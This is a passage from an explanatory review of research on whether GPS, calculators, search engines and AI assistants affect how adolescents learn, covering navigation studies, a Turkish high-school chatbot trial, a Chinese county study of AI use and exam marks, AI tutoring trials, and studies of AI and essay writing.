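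Two other studies give little sign that the general ability suffers. PsyPost reports an American study, mostly of young adults, in which people who used GPS more were no worse at finding their way through new places after seeing a map. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, tested 895 drivers aged 65 and over. Those who used GPS more rated their own ability to orient themselves lower, but they did no worse on tests of it. The participants had been driving for about 49 years on average, so most must have learned to find their way long before they had GPS. Their test results are what one would expect if a well-established skill survives a tool that replaces it. But nearly nine in ten GPS users used it on only some journeys or fewer, so they were still getting plenty of practice at navigating without it.

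The design of the tool may also matter. *Get the unbalance right*, a study of offloading in route planning, suggests that navigation aids that encourage people to learn a mental map can help them get around without weakening their knowledge of the area.

We can't learn much about teenagers from any of this research. Miola and colleagues excluded studies of children and set their minimum age at 16 because many Americans can start to drive then. A 12-year-old who always finds her way by phone might never learn to build a mental map, but researchers did not look for that in these studies.

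### Growing up on a grid

The best evidence that childhood experience has a lasting effect on navigation comes from a video game. In Sea Hero Quest, players look at a map, then steer a small boat to a series of checkpoints from memory. *How the environment shapes our ability to navigate* (Spiers, Coutrot and Hornberger, 2022) summarises a Nature paper their team published that year, led by Coutrot, which used data from 397,162 players in 38 countries. On average, people who said they had grown up in a city did worse than people who had grown up outside one. This was true of men and women and of players of all ages.

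The gap was largest in countries such as the United States and Canada, where many cities have a grid plan. To test whether the grid was responsible, the researchers measured how consistently the streets in each country's ten largest cities followed the same few directions. Chicago's streets mostly run in two directions, while Prague's run in many. Growing up in a city was a larger disadvantage in countries with more grid-like cities.

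A child in Chicago can often find the way by counting blocks, whereas a child in Prague has to keep track of streets that bend. This may give the Prague child more practice at the kind of navigation the game requires. But people from grid-like cities did slightly better on the game's grid-like levels. Growing up in a grid seems to have made them good at navigating grids and less good at navigating other layouts.

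The finding is relevant to teenagers and AI because, in a follow-up experiment, where people grew up predicted how well they navigated, but where they lived at the time did not. If only recent practice mattered, the result should have been the reverse. No study of calculators, GPS or search engines provides comparable evidence, because none follows people from childhood or separates early use from recent use.

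The evidence does not yet show a sensitive period. People may have spent 18 years where they grew up and only two where they live now, so the childhood effect could come from the amount of practice rather than its timing. "Growing up" also covers everything from infancy to the late teens, so the finding doesn't single out adolescence. The analysis adjusted for age, gender and education, but families who live in cities may differ from other families in other ways. With nearly 400,000 players, the analysis could clearly detect even a very small difference.

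The finding also concerns street layout rather than satellite navigation. A grid makes navigation easier, but a child still has to find her own way without instructions. Players in their fifties grew up without satellite navigation. The study is therefore not evidence that giving a 12-year-old GPS will damage her sense of direction for life, although it does make the idea worth testing.

### What people remember when they can look it up

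The best-known study of search engines and memory is a 2011 paper in Science by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, which described four experiments. In the first, students answered easy or difficult trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. A word that is already on someone's mind tends to distract them, so they name its colour more slowly. After difficult questions, students were particularly slow with words such as "Google" and "Yahoo", compared with other brand names such as "Nike". Sparrow and colleagues concluded that when people don't know an answer, they automatically think of the internet.

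That result has not held up. A 2018 project that repeated 21 prominent social science experiments included this one, with 234 people, and did not find the effect. Sparrow objected that the project had shown people the same words more than once, and that its computer terms, taken from an experiment run in 2006, were out of date. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, took these objections into account, updated the words and repeated the experiment in Germany. The results from 89 people were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Hesselmann also points out that the original paper based its main analysis on just four words, and that it is unclear whether 46 or 69 students took part.

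The other experiments in the 2011 paper are more relevant to learning. People who expected to be able to look information up later remembered less of it but were better at remembering where to find it. Neither of the replications tested this. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, mention the failed replications and treat the whole 2011 paper as history instead of evidence. That seems right for the experiment with coloured words, but the failed replications provide very little evidence about the memory experiments. Margondai and colleagues also cite a 2016 review in which Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert concluded more generally that offloading helps people with the task at hand, but that they then remember less of what they offloaded.

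It is usually sensible not to memorize a fact that one can look up. This becomes a problem when a student needs to remember the fact in order to reason. If she is writing about whether cities should ban cars, she can look up how much pollution cars cause, but she won't think to do so unless she already knows that pollution is part of the argument.

*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) is the main attempt to combine the research. It covers 22 articles and 30,889 people, and reports a moderate overall effect of frequent searching on memory and thinking. The average is hard to interpret because the studies measured very different things. The studies Gong and Yang cite include a comparison of reading exams on screen and on paper, and a trial of smartphone memory training for older adults, neither of which is about searching the internet.

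Some of the paper's conclusions also don't follow from its results. Gong and Yang say that North Americans are more susceptible to the effect, but their figure for North America is negative, which on their scale should mean a smaller effect. They also say that people who know more are less affected, but the paper reports no analysis that tests this. The claim would fit the finding that calculators held back only the children who didn't know their multiplication facts.

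Two other studies are about judgement more than memory. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that people who had just searched the internet for explanations thought they could explain more themselves, even on topics they had not looked up. They seemed to mistake information available online for their own knowledge. A student who makes this mistake the night before an exam will stop revising too early. In 2017, Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin found that people who had used the internet to answer some questions were more likely to use it for the next ones, even when those were easier. This is closer to the habit people fear than Armitage's experiment, in which 8- and 9-year-olds became more selective after the experimenters had made them use a tool. But the 2017 study shows the habit only within one session, and a person who looks up an easy answer may still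 know it.

This research also includes almost no children. The participants in Gong and Yang's review were aged 12 to 89, and age made no significant difference to the results. But the one study of adolescents they describe, of pupils with an average age of 15, was about problematic internet use. A review with so few teenagers could easily miss a difference between them and adults.

### Whether assistants are different

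People have long worried about tools like these. Plato has Socrates warn that writing will make people forgetful, but few would now give up writing to improve their memories. Margondai and colleagues present the case that AI may turn out the same way. Calculators did not generally weaken arithmetic. A meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used technology were less likely to have cognitive impairment, the opposite of what "digital dementia" would predict.

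The evidence from older adults is weaker than it looks, since people whose minds are failing may stop using computers. It also concerns whether adults keep abilities they already have, not whether adolescents develop them. Fears that a technology will erode a skill can fade because the skill survives, as mental arithmetic did in schools that kept teaching and testing it, or because the skill declines and people decide they don't need it. Few people mind if nobody can recite a long poem from memory, but losing the ability to judge an argument would probably bother them more.

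The opposing case is that assistants can replace reasoning itself. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast this with offloading, in which a person gives a tool a particular task but still directs the thinking. A student can also outsource her work without surrendering her judgement. If she submits an assistant's essay after checking it carefully, she still misses the practice of writing it.

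In three experiments, Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, but most people think of ten. Some participants could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

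In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those without the assistant got 46% of the puzzles right. Those who could use it got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people who had worked alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Fisher's participants had overrated themselves in a similar way after searching the internet.

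The 80% figure exaggerates how much people surrendered. The assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already thought "ten cents" and then saw the assistant agree would count as having surrendered. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm, and is still substantial. In the third experiment, some people earned money for correct answers and found out after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others, so surrender isn't inevitable. Because they got the money and the feedback together, it is impossible to say which helped.

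These experiments show that people accept an assistant's reasoning very readily. None of them tested whether using the assistant made people worse at solving puzzles without it afterwards, or compared teenagers with adults. They therefore don't show whether using an assistant makes people lose the ability to reason or keeps them from developing it.

Shaw and Nave use calculators and GPS as examples of ordinary offloading. Yet elsewhere in the same paper, they list following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets among the ways people hand their reasoning to machines. The confusion is understandable, because a driver can use GPS either way. She can look at the whole route, decide that she prefers the coast road and use the directions as a backup, or she can turn left whenever the phone tells her to. So the distinction depends partly on the person, though some tools make surrender much easier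 than others:

| Tool | What it can take over | Who usually decides when to use it | How often it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The arithmetic, once the user has chosen the calculation | The teacher, in most of the research | Almost never, if the user presses the right keys |
| Satellite navigation | Choosing the route and keeping track of it | The driver | Occasionally, and a closed road soon makes it obvious |
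| Search engine | Finding and storing facts | The user | It varies from page to page |
| AI assistant | Any of these, and also the reasoning and the writing | The student, for most homework | It varies with the task, and wrong answers can be as fluent as right ones |

The first column supports the view that assistants are different from the older tools. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply, and a pupil using a traditional search engine still has to read several pages, compare them and write something. (A search engine that writes its own summary is much closer to an assistant.) Of the three older tools, turn-by-turn navigation is the most like an assistant, because it takes over the whole task. The evidence that it causes lasting harm is weak, but its effects on people who never learned to navigate without it are largely unknown.

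How much of the work an assistant takes over depends on what the student asks it to do. If she asks when London introduced its congestion charge, she is using it as a search engine, so research on search engines is a reasonable guide, and she may forget the date. If she asks it for the whole essay, research on the older tools is a much poorer guide. Margondai and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts. They call this a hypothesis with only limited early evidence.

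How often a tool is wrong matters less than the idea of surrender suggests. Errors make an assistant more dangerous to someone who relies on its answers, particularly because people find it so persuasive. In the last of the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But assistants are improving. Margondai and colleagues note that an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, so a good assistant will rarely be wrong about a 14-year-old's algebra. Correct answers protect her homework mark but give her no practice. In Rittle-Johnson's experiment, beginners learned less with calculators, even though the calculators gave the right answers. A more reliable assistant may make things worse, because a student who never catches it making a mistake has less reason to try the problem herself.

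Adults seem to use GPS less where they already know the way, and they have an obvious reason to learn the roads near their homes. But a student with an essay due the next day has an incentive to let an AI assistant write it. The good results for calculators came largely from supervised lessons, so they may not apply to teenagers who work alone and decide for themselves when to use an assistant.

The closest precedent for an assistant that writes the whole essay may be a person rather than a tool. Students have always been able to copy a friend's homework or get an older brother to write it, and teachers have never thought that students learned much this way. But they needed someone who was willing and available to help. An assistant is available every evening, for every subject, so a student can now do regularly what most students could once do only occasionally.

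## AI assistants and the learning of mathematics and reasoning at school

The best-known experiment on AI assistants and schoolwork took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, usually aged 14 to 17. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which together covered roughly 15% of the term's curriculum.

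Each session began with a teacher reviewing a topic the class had already covered. The students then worked through practice problems. Finally, they took an exam, without books or laptops, in which every problem closely resembled one they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

Only the help available during practice differed. The researchers randomly assigned classes to three groups. One group had just their textbooks and notes, another also had an ordinary chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the third had a tutor version of the same chatbot.

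*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reproduces the instructions for a problem about finding the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The ordinary chatbot was told to tutor the student and do as she asked, so it usually gave her the answer if she asked for it. The tutor version had the correct answer, the steps to reach it, and the mistakes that teachers expected, such as taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. It was told to ask what the student had tried, start with as little help as possible and never give her the full solution. If she had made no progress, it was to ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

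The table gives average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had only textbooks.

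The 17% fall amounts to only about five marks in 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation, because the exam was hard and scores were low. The simpler, preregistered comparison gives a loss of 3.5 marks (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.7), which is still a large effect for a single practice period.

Students who had used the ordinary chatbot mistakenly thought they had learned as much and done as well on the exam as students without it. Those who had used the tutor version thought they had done better than they would have without it, which was also wrong.

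The chatbot made many mistakes, but they don't seem to explain the loss. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Students did worse in practice on the problems it tended to get wrong, but there was no clear sign that its faulty methods hurt them on the matching exam problems. Students also copied arithmetic errors that high-school students should be able to spot. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were copying answers without working through them. A more accurate chatbot would therefore have raised their practice scores further but probably done little for their exam scores.

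Unlike the ordinary version, the tutor version withheld the answer and had access to the correct one. The experiment can't show which of these differences protected its users. The exam also came straight after practice, so it gives little evidence of what students remembered a month later. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that the team had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. A better tutor might improve learning as well as prevent a loss.

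### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Four sessions can't show what happens when students use an assistant for years. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) analysed the marks of 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, roughly ages 12 to 18, in one county in central China. The students chose whether to use AI and what to use it for. Between late 2022 and June 2025, the share who said they used it rose from almost zero to about 80%. The county's education bureau supplied their marks for homework and monthly closed-book exams, and an online system recorded how long each homework assignment took.

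The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Comparing users with non-users at one moment could mislead, because the two groups might already have differed before anyone used AI. Suppose a group of students averages 104 in September, starts using AI in October and averages 86 in April. Over the same months, the average for students who never use AI goes from 100 to 102. The users' average fell by 18 points while the other group's rose by 2, so the estimated effect is a loss of 20 points. The users' 4-point lead in September doesn't affect this estimate. But the estimate is right only if the users would also have gained 2 points without AI, and nobody can observe that directly.

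Strömberg and colleagues made this comparison separately for each month's new AI users, then averaged the results. Six to ten months after students began using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their monthly exam scores 20% lower than they would otherwise have been. They spent about 45 minutes on an assignment, down from 64. Before they started using AI, their exam scores had risen and fallen with those of non-users and differed by only about 0.2%.

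The study also covers the entrance exams for high school and college, which students take at the end of grades 9 and 12. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the high-school exam and 18% lower on the college exam. Across all users, scores were only about 7% lower on average, because most had started more recently. Strömberg and colleagues attribute the later appearance of losses on entrance exams to their covering several years of work, including what students learned before they used AI, whereas monthly exams cover recent lessons.

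The researchers inferred outsourcing from the time homework took, because they could not see what the students typed. Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among those who had used it for more than five months, 81% took less time, and these students had high homework marks but very low exam marks. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes had better homework marks than non-users, and similar exam marks. Their exam scores before they used AI had been about average, so they were not simply the best students.

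People have drawn opposite lessons from that last group. Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued that students who use AI do as well as others or better after accounting for study time. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay about the research, replies that this adjustment removes the main finding. The essay is right, because spending less time on homework is probably one of the main ways AI lowers students' marks. But Richards's comparison counts against the idea that students learn less whenever they use an assistant, however hard they work. It can't show that outsourcers would recover if someone made them work for an hour, because the students who kept working may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to learn with AI.

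The essay also overstates how common the problem was. It says that half of all students had fully outsourced their homework, but the paper's figure is half of those who had used AI for more than five months.

### How much of the fall AI caused

The estimated losses are 1.4 standard deviations on the monthly exams and 1.3 to 1.5 on the entrance exams. A fall of 1.4 would move an average student to about the 8th percentile. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls these losses "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research, though he finds the study careful and expects its findings to be broadly right.

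Strömberg and colleagues say the figure looks large partly because they averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects. A student who is weak in physics may be strong in English, so these averages vary only about half as much as marks in one subject, and the same fall in marks equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22% of the average mark, or 0.84 of a standard deviation.

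That explanation is correct, but 0.84 is still about four times the loss in the Turkish experiment. The researchers call the two results similar because both are close to 20% of the average mark. However, a percentage of the average depends on how hard the exam is, and in Turkey 17% was only about five marks in 100.

The losses are also large relative to the amount of work that students skipped. Homework time fell by 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is unusually good practice, that students who outsourced it probably outsourced smaller tasks too, and that they may then have learned less in class. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure learning in class or the outsourcing of other tasks.

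The pattern across subjects is harder to explain. Two-thirds of students said they used AI for mathematics, but only 30 to 40% said they used it for subjects such as politics and geography. Yet marks fell by an average of 27% in the social sciences, against 22% in science and mathematics. If only the students who used AI for politics homework lost marks in politics, they would have had to lose roughly half the average mark or more. Either the harm spread to subjects where students did their own homework, or something besides outsourcing lowered their marks.

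The dates when students started using AI are another weak point. In June 2025, teachers asked students to look up when they had registered with each AI tool, but nobody checked whether they did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if students had reported starting later than they did, their marks would have begun to fall before the reported date, which did not happen. If students had reported starting earlier than they did, the harm would only seem to develop more slowly.

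This argument does not account for the earliest users. Some students said they had started in September or October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the paper's estimate their exam scores were already about 25% lower five months later. Misremembered dates can't explain a fall that had already happened. These students, then in grades 7 and 10, may have used some other tool, such as an app that finds answers to homework questions, or their marks may have fallen for a different reason. The entrance-exam losses of 18 and 24% are based on students who said they had started by June 2023, two months before the release of Doubao, one of the most popular AI tools in the county. It is therefore doubtful that those figures measure the effect of two years with a capable assistant.

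Students also chose when to start, and something else in their lives could have both led them to use AI and hurt their marks. Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work in another part of China. Such shocks could explain some of the result but not most of it, because the researchers found only five students whose average fell by 20% within six months when they were not using AI.

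Other checks support the researchers' conclusion. Exam scores also fell by about 23% on county-wide papers, so the drop can't be due to teachers changing their own exams. Scores fell by 5% among students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week, and by 30% among those who reported using it for five hours or more. Heavy users may include students who had already given up on schoolwork, but this pattern would also be expected if AI caused the drop.

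The Turkish experiment assigned chatbots at random and also found a loss, so it is reasonable to believe that outsourcing lowered exam marks in China, though the size of the loss there is much less certain. The estimated effect of five months' use had shrunk to about 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students and teachers were adapting.

### Why younger students lost more

Students in lower secondary school (roughly ages 12 to 15) lost 24% on the monthly exams, while those in upper secondary school lost 17%. This is the most direct evidence so far that younger adolescents are worse affected than older ones.

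The younger students' larger loss does not show that an hour of outsourcing work to AI does more harm at 13 than at 17. They may have lost more because they outsourced more. Teachers told the researchers that high-school students did more of their work under supervision and faced tighter restrictions on using AI. The two groups also took different exams, so losses expressed as percentages of the average mark are hard to compare.

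Boys lost 21.6% and girls 18.4%, and the extra hours boys spent using AI account for most of that gap. The same calculation for the two levels of school would help to show whether younger students are more sensitive to AI use or just use it more.

Skill does not explain the results in a simple way either. The third of students with the best marks before AI lost 24% and the weakest third lost 16%, the opposite of what we would expect if the least skilled always lost the most. But the monthly exams test new material, on which even strong students are beginners, and strong students may normally learn more from their homework. In Turkey, the loss did not differ significantly between students with higher and lower grades.

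### Trials in which AI tutors helped

The tutor version in the Turkish trial prevented a loss but did not produce a gain. Several other trials with school pupils have found gains, though most were much smaller than the losses reported in China.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. The paper is by researchers at Google and Eedi, a British company that runs a mathematics platform. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, they received a prewritten hint, a live chat with a human tutor, or a live chat with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and approved about three-quarters with trivial changes or none.

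The most informative result comes from the first question of the next unit, which pupils answered without help. Those who had chatted with LearnLM got it right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The advantage over hints is convincing, but the advantage over human tutors could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points. These results rest on a single multiple-choice question per unit, and the trial does not show how LearnLM would have done unsupervised.

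*One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning organisation Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The schools' version of Khanmigo coached pupils without giving them answers. The intervention raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 of a standard deviation over a school year, and the researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 for a full year of active use. Because pupils also had Khan Academy's exercises, Khanmigo may account for only part of the gain.

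Two trials in Africa found larger effects. Google DeepMind's trial with junior secondary pupils in Sierra Leone raised mathematics scores by 0.258 of a standard deviation, according to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026). One caveat in the article is that pupils there start from a low level, which leaves more room for large gains from any effective teaching.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial of 759 secondary students in Nigeria, some of whom practised English with a chatbot. The programme lasted six weeks, with teachers supporting the students, and ended with a test on paper (Marginal Revolution, *More on the AI virtual tutor*, 2025). Demombynes puts the gain at 0.31 standard deviations. The test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the programme had taught directly, so that figure may overstate how much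 English the students learned.

An assistant can also give students more work to do. gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* describes a trial in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote and adapted practice problems for individual high-school students.

These trials show that AI tutoring can help adolescents learn, but most of them tested it in organised sessions, with adults involved or with a tool that held back answers. A 14-year-old alone with her homework can open a different chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues point out that tutoring tools are already cheap or free in China, yet most of the students they studied used general assistants. We therefore can't infer from good results with a tutor at school how AI affects the same pupils' learning in the evening.

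A trial that Chen registered in July (2026, *Learning with Machines*) could help to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of how students use it. Ninth-graders in eight rural Chinese middle schools will use Doubao for two hours a day, in a fixed sequence that includes a short test, feedback on it and adaptive practice. Many of Strömberg's students, who were the same age, used Doubao on their own. If scores rise in Chen's trial, the same assistant will have helped students when someone else planned the session.

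### From exam marks to reasoning

None of these studies measured reasoning separately from schoolwork. The Turkish exam was far from doing so because its problems closely resembled the practice problems. A student could fail the question about parallel lines because she had never learned that they have equal slopes, and still reason well about what she did know.

The Chinese entrance exams are a better test of reasoning, but they also test knowledge of the content. Strömberg and colleagues explain that one problem may combine algebra, geometry and functions without indicating which method to use, so students have to work out how to approach it. If a student outsourced two years of homework and missed the content, she would do badly even if her reasoning had developed normally.

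Marks fell in all nine subjects, including those for which most students said they didn't use AI. One would expect this if outsourcing had weakened reasoning in general, but a loss of interest in school would explain it equally well. The losses ranged from 9% in Chinese to 27% in the social sciences, and the study can't show whether this is because some subjects demand more reasoning or more memorising.

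The most prominent claim about AI and students' higher-order thinking comes from a 2025 meta-analysis of 51 studies, in which Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan reported that ChatGPT improved it by about 0.46 of a standard deviation. The journal has since retracted the paper, as Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reports. Neither the meta-analysis nor its retraction shows how AI affects adolescents' reasoning. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) concludes that general-purpose assistants can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance.

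A direct test would give adolescents unfamiliar problems that need little subject knowledge, or short arguments with a hidden flaw, before and after several months of using an assistant. They would work without the assistant both times. Mathematics marks are a poor substitute because practice at one kind of task often does little to improve performance on another, as Knoll and colleagues found with their reasoning puzzles.

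Since schooling raises intelligence scores, losing enough practice at school could slow the development of reasoning. But the Chinese students spent about 35 hours a week in class whether or not they did their own homework, so we can't tell from even a large fall in their exam marks whether their reasoning suffered.

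## AI assistants and learning to write

In the Chinese county, AI users' marks fell least in Chinese, but a language exam tests reading as well as writing, and its mark can't show which part of a student's writing has suffered. Knowing how people learn to write helps identify what an assistant might interfere with. Learning to write takes far longer than learning to find the slope of a line.

### How writing develops

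A six-year-old who wants to write "the dog ran away" has to think about how to form each letter and spell each word. This part of writing, called transcription, can take so much attention that the child forgets how the sentence was going to end. Practice makes it automatic. *The cumulative effects of AI-generated feedback on syntactic development* (Xiao and Sun, 2026) describes three stages in learning a skill of this kind. A learner first recalls a rule with effort, then applies it with less thought, and finally does it fluently. By the early teens, most pupils can spell and write common words without much thought.

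In *The Psychology of Written Composition* (1987), Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia described the next steps in learning to write. Children start with "knowledge telling", in which they think of something that fits the topic, write it down and use it to think of the next thing. A child writing about banning cars might say that cars are noisy, that they cause pollution and that the child's uncle has an electric one. This works well enough for describing a holiday, but it doesn't produce much of an argument.

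More skilled writers use "knowledge transforming", in which they rework what they know to suit a purpose. Suppose a 14-year-old girl writes that banning cars would help shops, and then realises that a shopkeeper would ask about deliveries. To fix her essay, she has to think about cities. She finds out that lorries could deliver at night, so she narrows her claim to private cars in the daytime. Writing the essay has changed what she believes, so at this stage writing is also a way of reasoning.

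In *Training Writing Skills*, Ronald Kellogg (2008) added a third stage, "knowledge crafting", in which writers also keep track of how a reader will understand the text. He associates this stage with professional writers and estimates that the whole progression takes more than two decades of maturing, teaching and practice. A child who starts at five would therefore be over 25 at the end. It takes this long partly because writers must hold the ideas, the text and the reader in mind at once, which they can do only when the simpler parts of writing need little attention.

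Adolescence falls in the middle of this path, when many pupils are moving from telling their knowledge to transforming it. The move is uneven across topics, so a 15-year-old might transform her knowledge in an essay about football, which she knows well, but only tell it in an essay about the Reformation. Kellogg's timetable doesn't imply a sensitive period, because an adult beginner would need the practice too.

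### What an assistant can take over

Writers plan, turn ideas into sentences, judge the result and revise it, often going back and forth between these steps. An assistant can do any of them.

| Part of the work | What an assistant can supply | What a pupil normally learns by doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Reasons, examples and objections | To search her memory, tell a strong reason from a weak one and notice what she doesn't know |
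| Plan | An outline | To order reasons so that they support a claim, and to leave some out |
| Sentences | A full draft | To say exactly what she means, and to notice when a thought doesn't hold together |
| Revision | Criticism, corrections or a rewritten text | To read her own work as a stranger would and work out what is wrong with it |

Some evidence suggests that these parts are worth practising separately. Self-Regulated Strategy Development, a teaching method that covers planning and setting goals, improves the writing of pupils from elementary to high school, according to IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education. On developing ideas, Yan and colleagues cite a study in which undergraduates who gathered information with ChatGPT argued less well than those who used more demanding methods. In another study they cite, undergraduates gave classmates better feedback with AI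 help, but the improvement shrank when the help stopped.

Getting help with writing matters more at some stages of learning than at others. A six-year-old who dictates a story to a parent loses some handwriting practice but gets to think about the story, which helps her reach the next stage. A 14-year-old who asks an assistant for a draft skips the next stage, because people do much of their knowledge transforming while they struggle with sentences.

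### Brain activity during essay writing

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of AI and writing, used electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) while 54 adults wrote essays. In each of three sessions, one group of 18 used ChatGPT, another 18 used a search engine and the remaining 18 used no tools. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT.

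The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain areas during the first three sessions. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. When former ChatGPT users wrote unaided in the fourth session, their connectivity was reduced in two frequency bands. The term for this in the paper's subtitle is "accumulation of cognitive debt".

Connectivity here is a statistical measure of how closely the signals at two electrodes are related. It doesn't count the physical connections between nerve cells, so weaker connectivity doesn't mean that anyone lost brain tissue or became less intelligent. It may well mean that people did less of the composing themselves when they used ChatGPT. But in *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that it could also reflect changes in attention or strategy, or lower motivation.

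The result is also less consistent than the summary suggests. Stanković and colleagues note that in one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group with no tools. They calculate that the study needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data, and it is unclear how fully they corrected for the resulting false positives.

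The fourth session gives the most direct evidence on whether the effect lasts, but it is the weakest part of the study. Its 18 participants were split between two groups and wrote on topics they had already written about. No group wrote on a familiar topic with the same tool as before, so familiarity could explain some of the changes. The former ChatGPT users had also had three fewer sessions of practice at writing unaided in the laboratory than the no-tools group, which might explain differences between the groups even if ChatGPT had not weakened anything.

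People can't be expected to quote sentences they didn't write, and failing to do so doesn't show that they will write their next essay worse. The search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the group with no tools, so using a tool did not always make quoting harder. The study did not include school pupils, and writing three essays with an assistant is very different from using one for years.

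### Better essays a week later

An experiment with American undergraduates had nearly the opposite result. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes tested 211 students at Middlebury College, whose average age was 20. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an analytical essay on it. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use AI, and about two-thirds of that group did. All the students then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without help.

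| Outcome | Difference for students allowed to use AI | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | +0.27 standard deviations | No |
| Overall quality of first essay, written with AI allowed | +0.17 | Yes |
| Test a week later | +0.27 | No |
| Style and clarity of second essay, written unaided | +0.30 | No |
| Relevance of second essay to the question | +0.26 | No |
| Overall quality of second essay | +0.20 | Yes |

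The students with AI spent about as long on the task as the others, but the share of time they spent writing fell from about 53% to 48%, and the share they spent reading and searching rose. Cheating was more common in the AI group and may explain some of the immediate gain. Contractor and Reyes estimate that it explains at most about a third of the gain on the first test.

The second essays probably improved because the students understood the topic better, since people usually write more clearly about things they understand. Half an hour with less writing is unlikely to have made them better writers in general. To test writing skill, the researchers would have needed to set a new topic for the second essay. They also rated each essay on five qualities, and neither of the two significant gains would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five at once.

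How students used AI may have mattered. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to classify 49% of the users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 32% as having it do the work. The second group's first essays were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later were no better. In the unaided essays, students who had worked with the AI still had an advantage of 0.22 standard deviations, though this could easily be due to chance. Students also chose how to use the AI, so the advantage may reflect more curious students asking for explanations.

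This experiment contradicts the Chinese results less than it seems to. The students were in a laboratory with little else to do, so they spent any time they saved on the same topic. A 14-year-old at home can stop working early, and homework time in China fell by about a third. Middlebury's students are also unusually strong, with an average SAT score of 1386 out of 1600, and those with the lowest grades gained almost nothing from AI. If the same is true in schools, AI may help the weakest pupils least.

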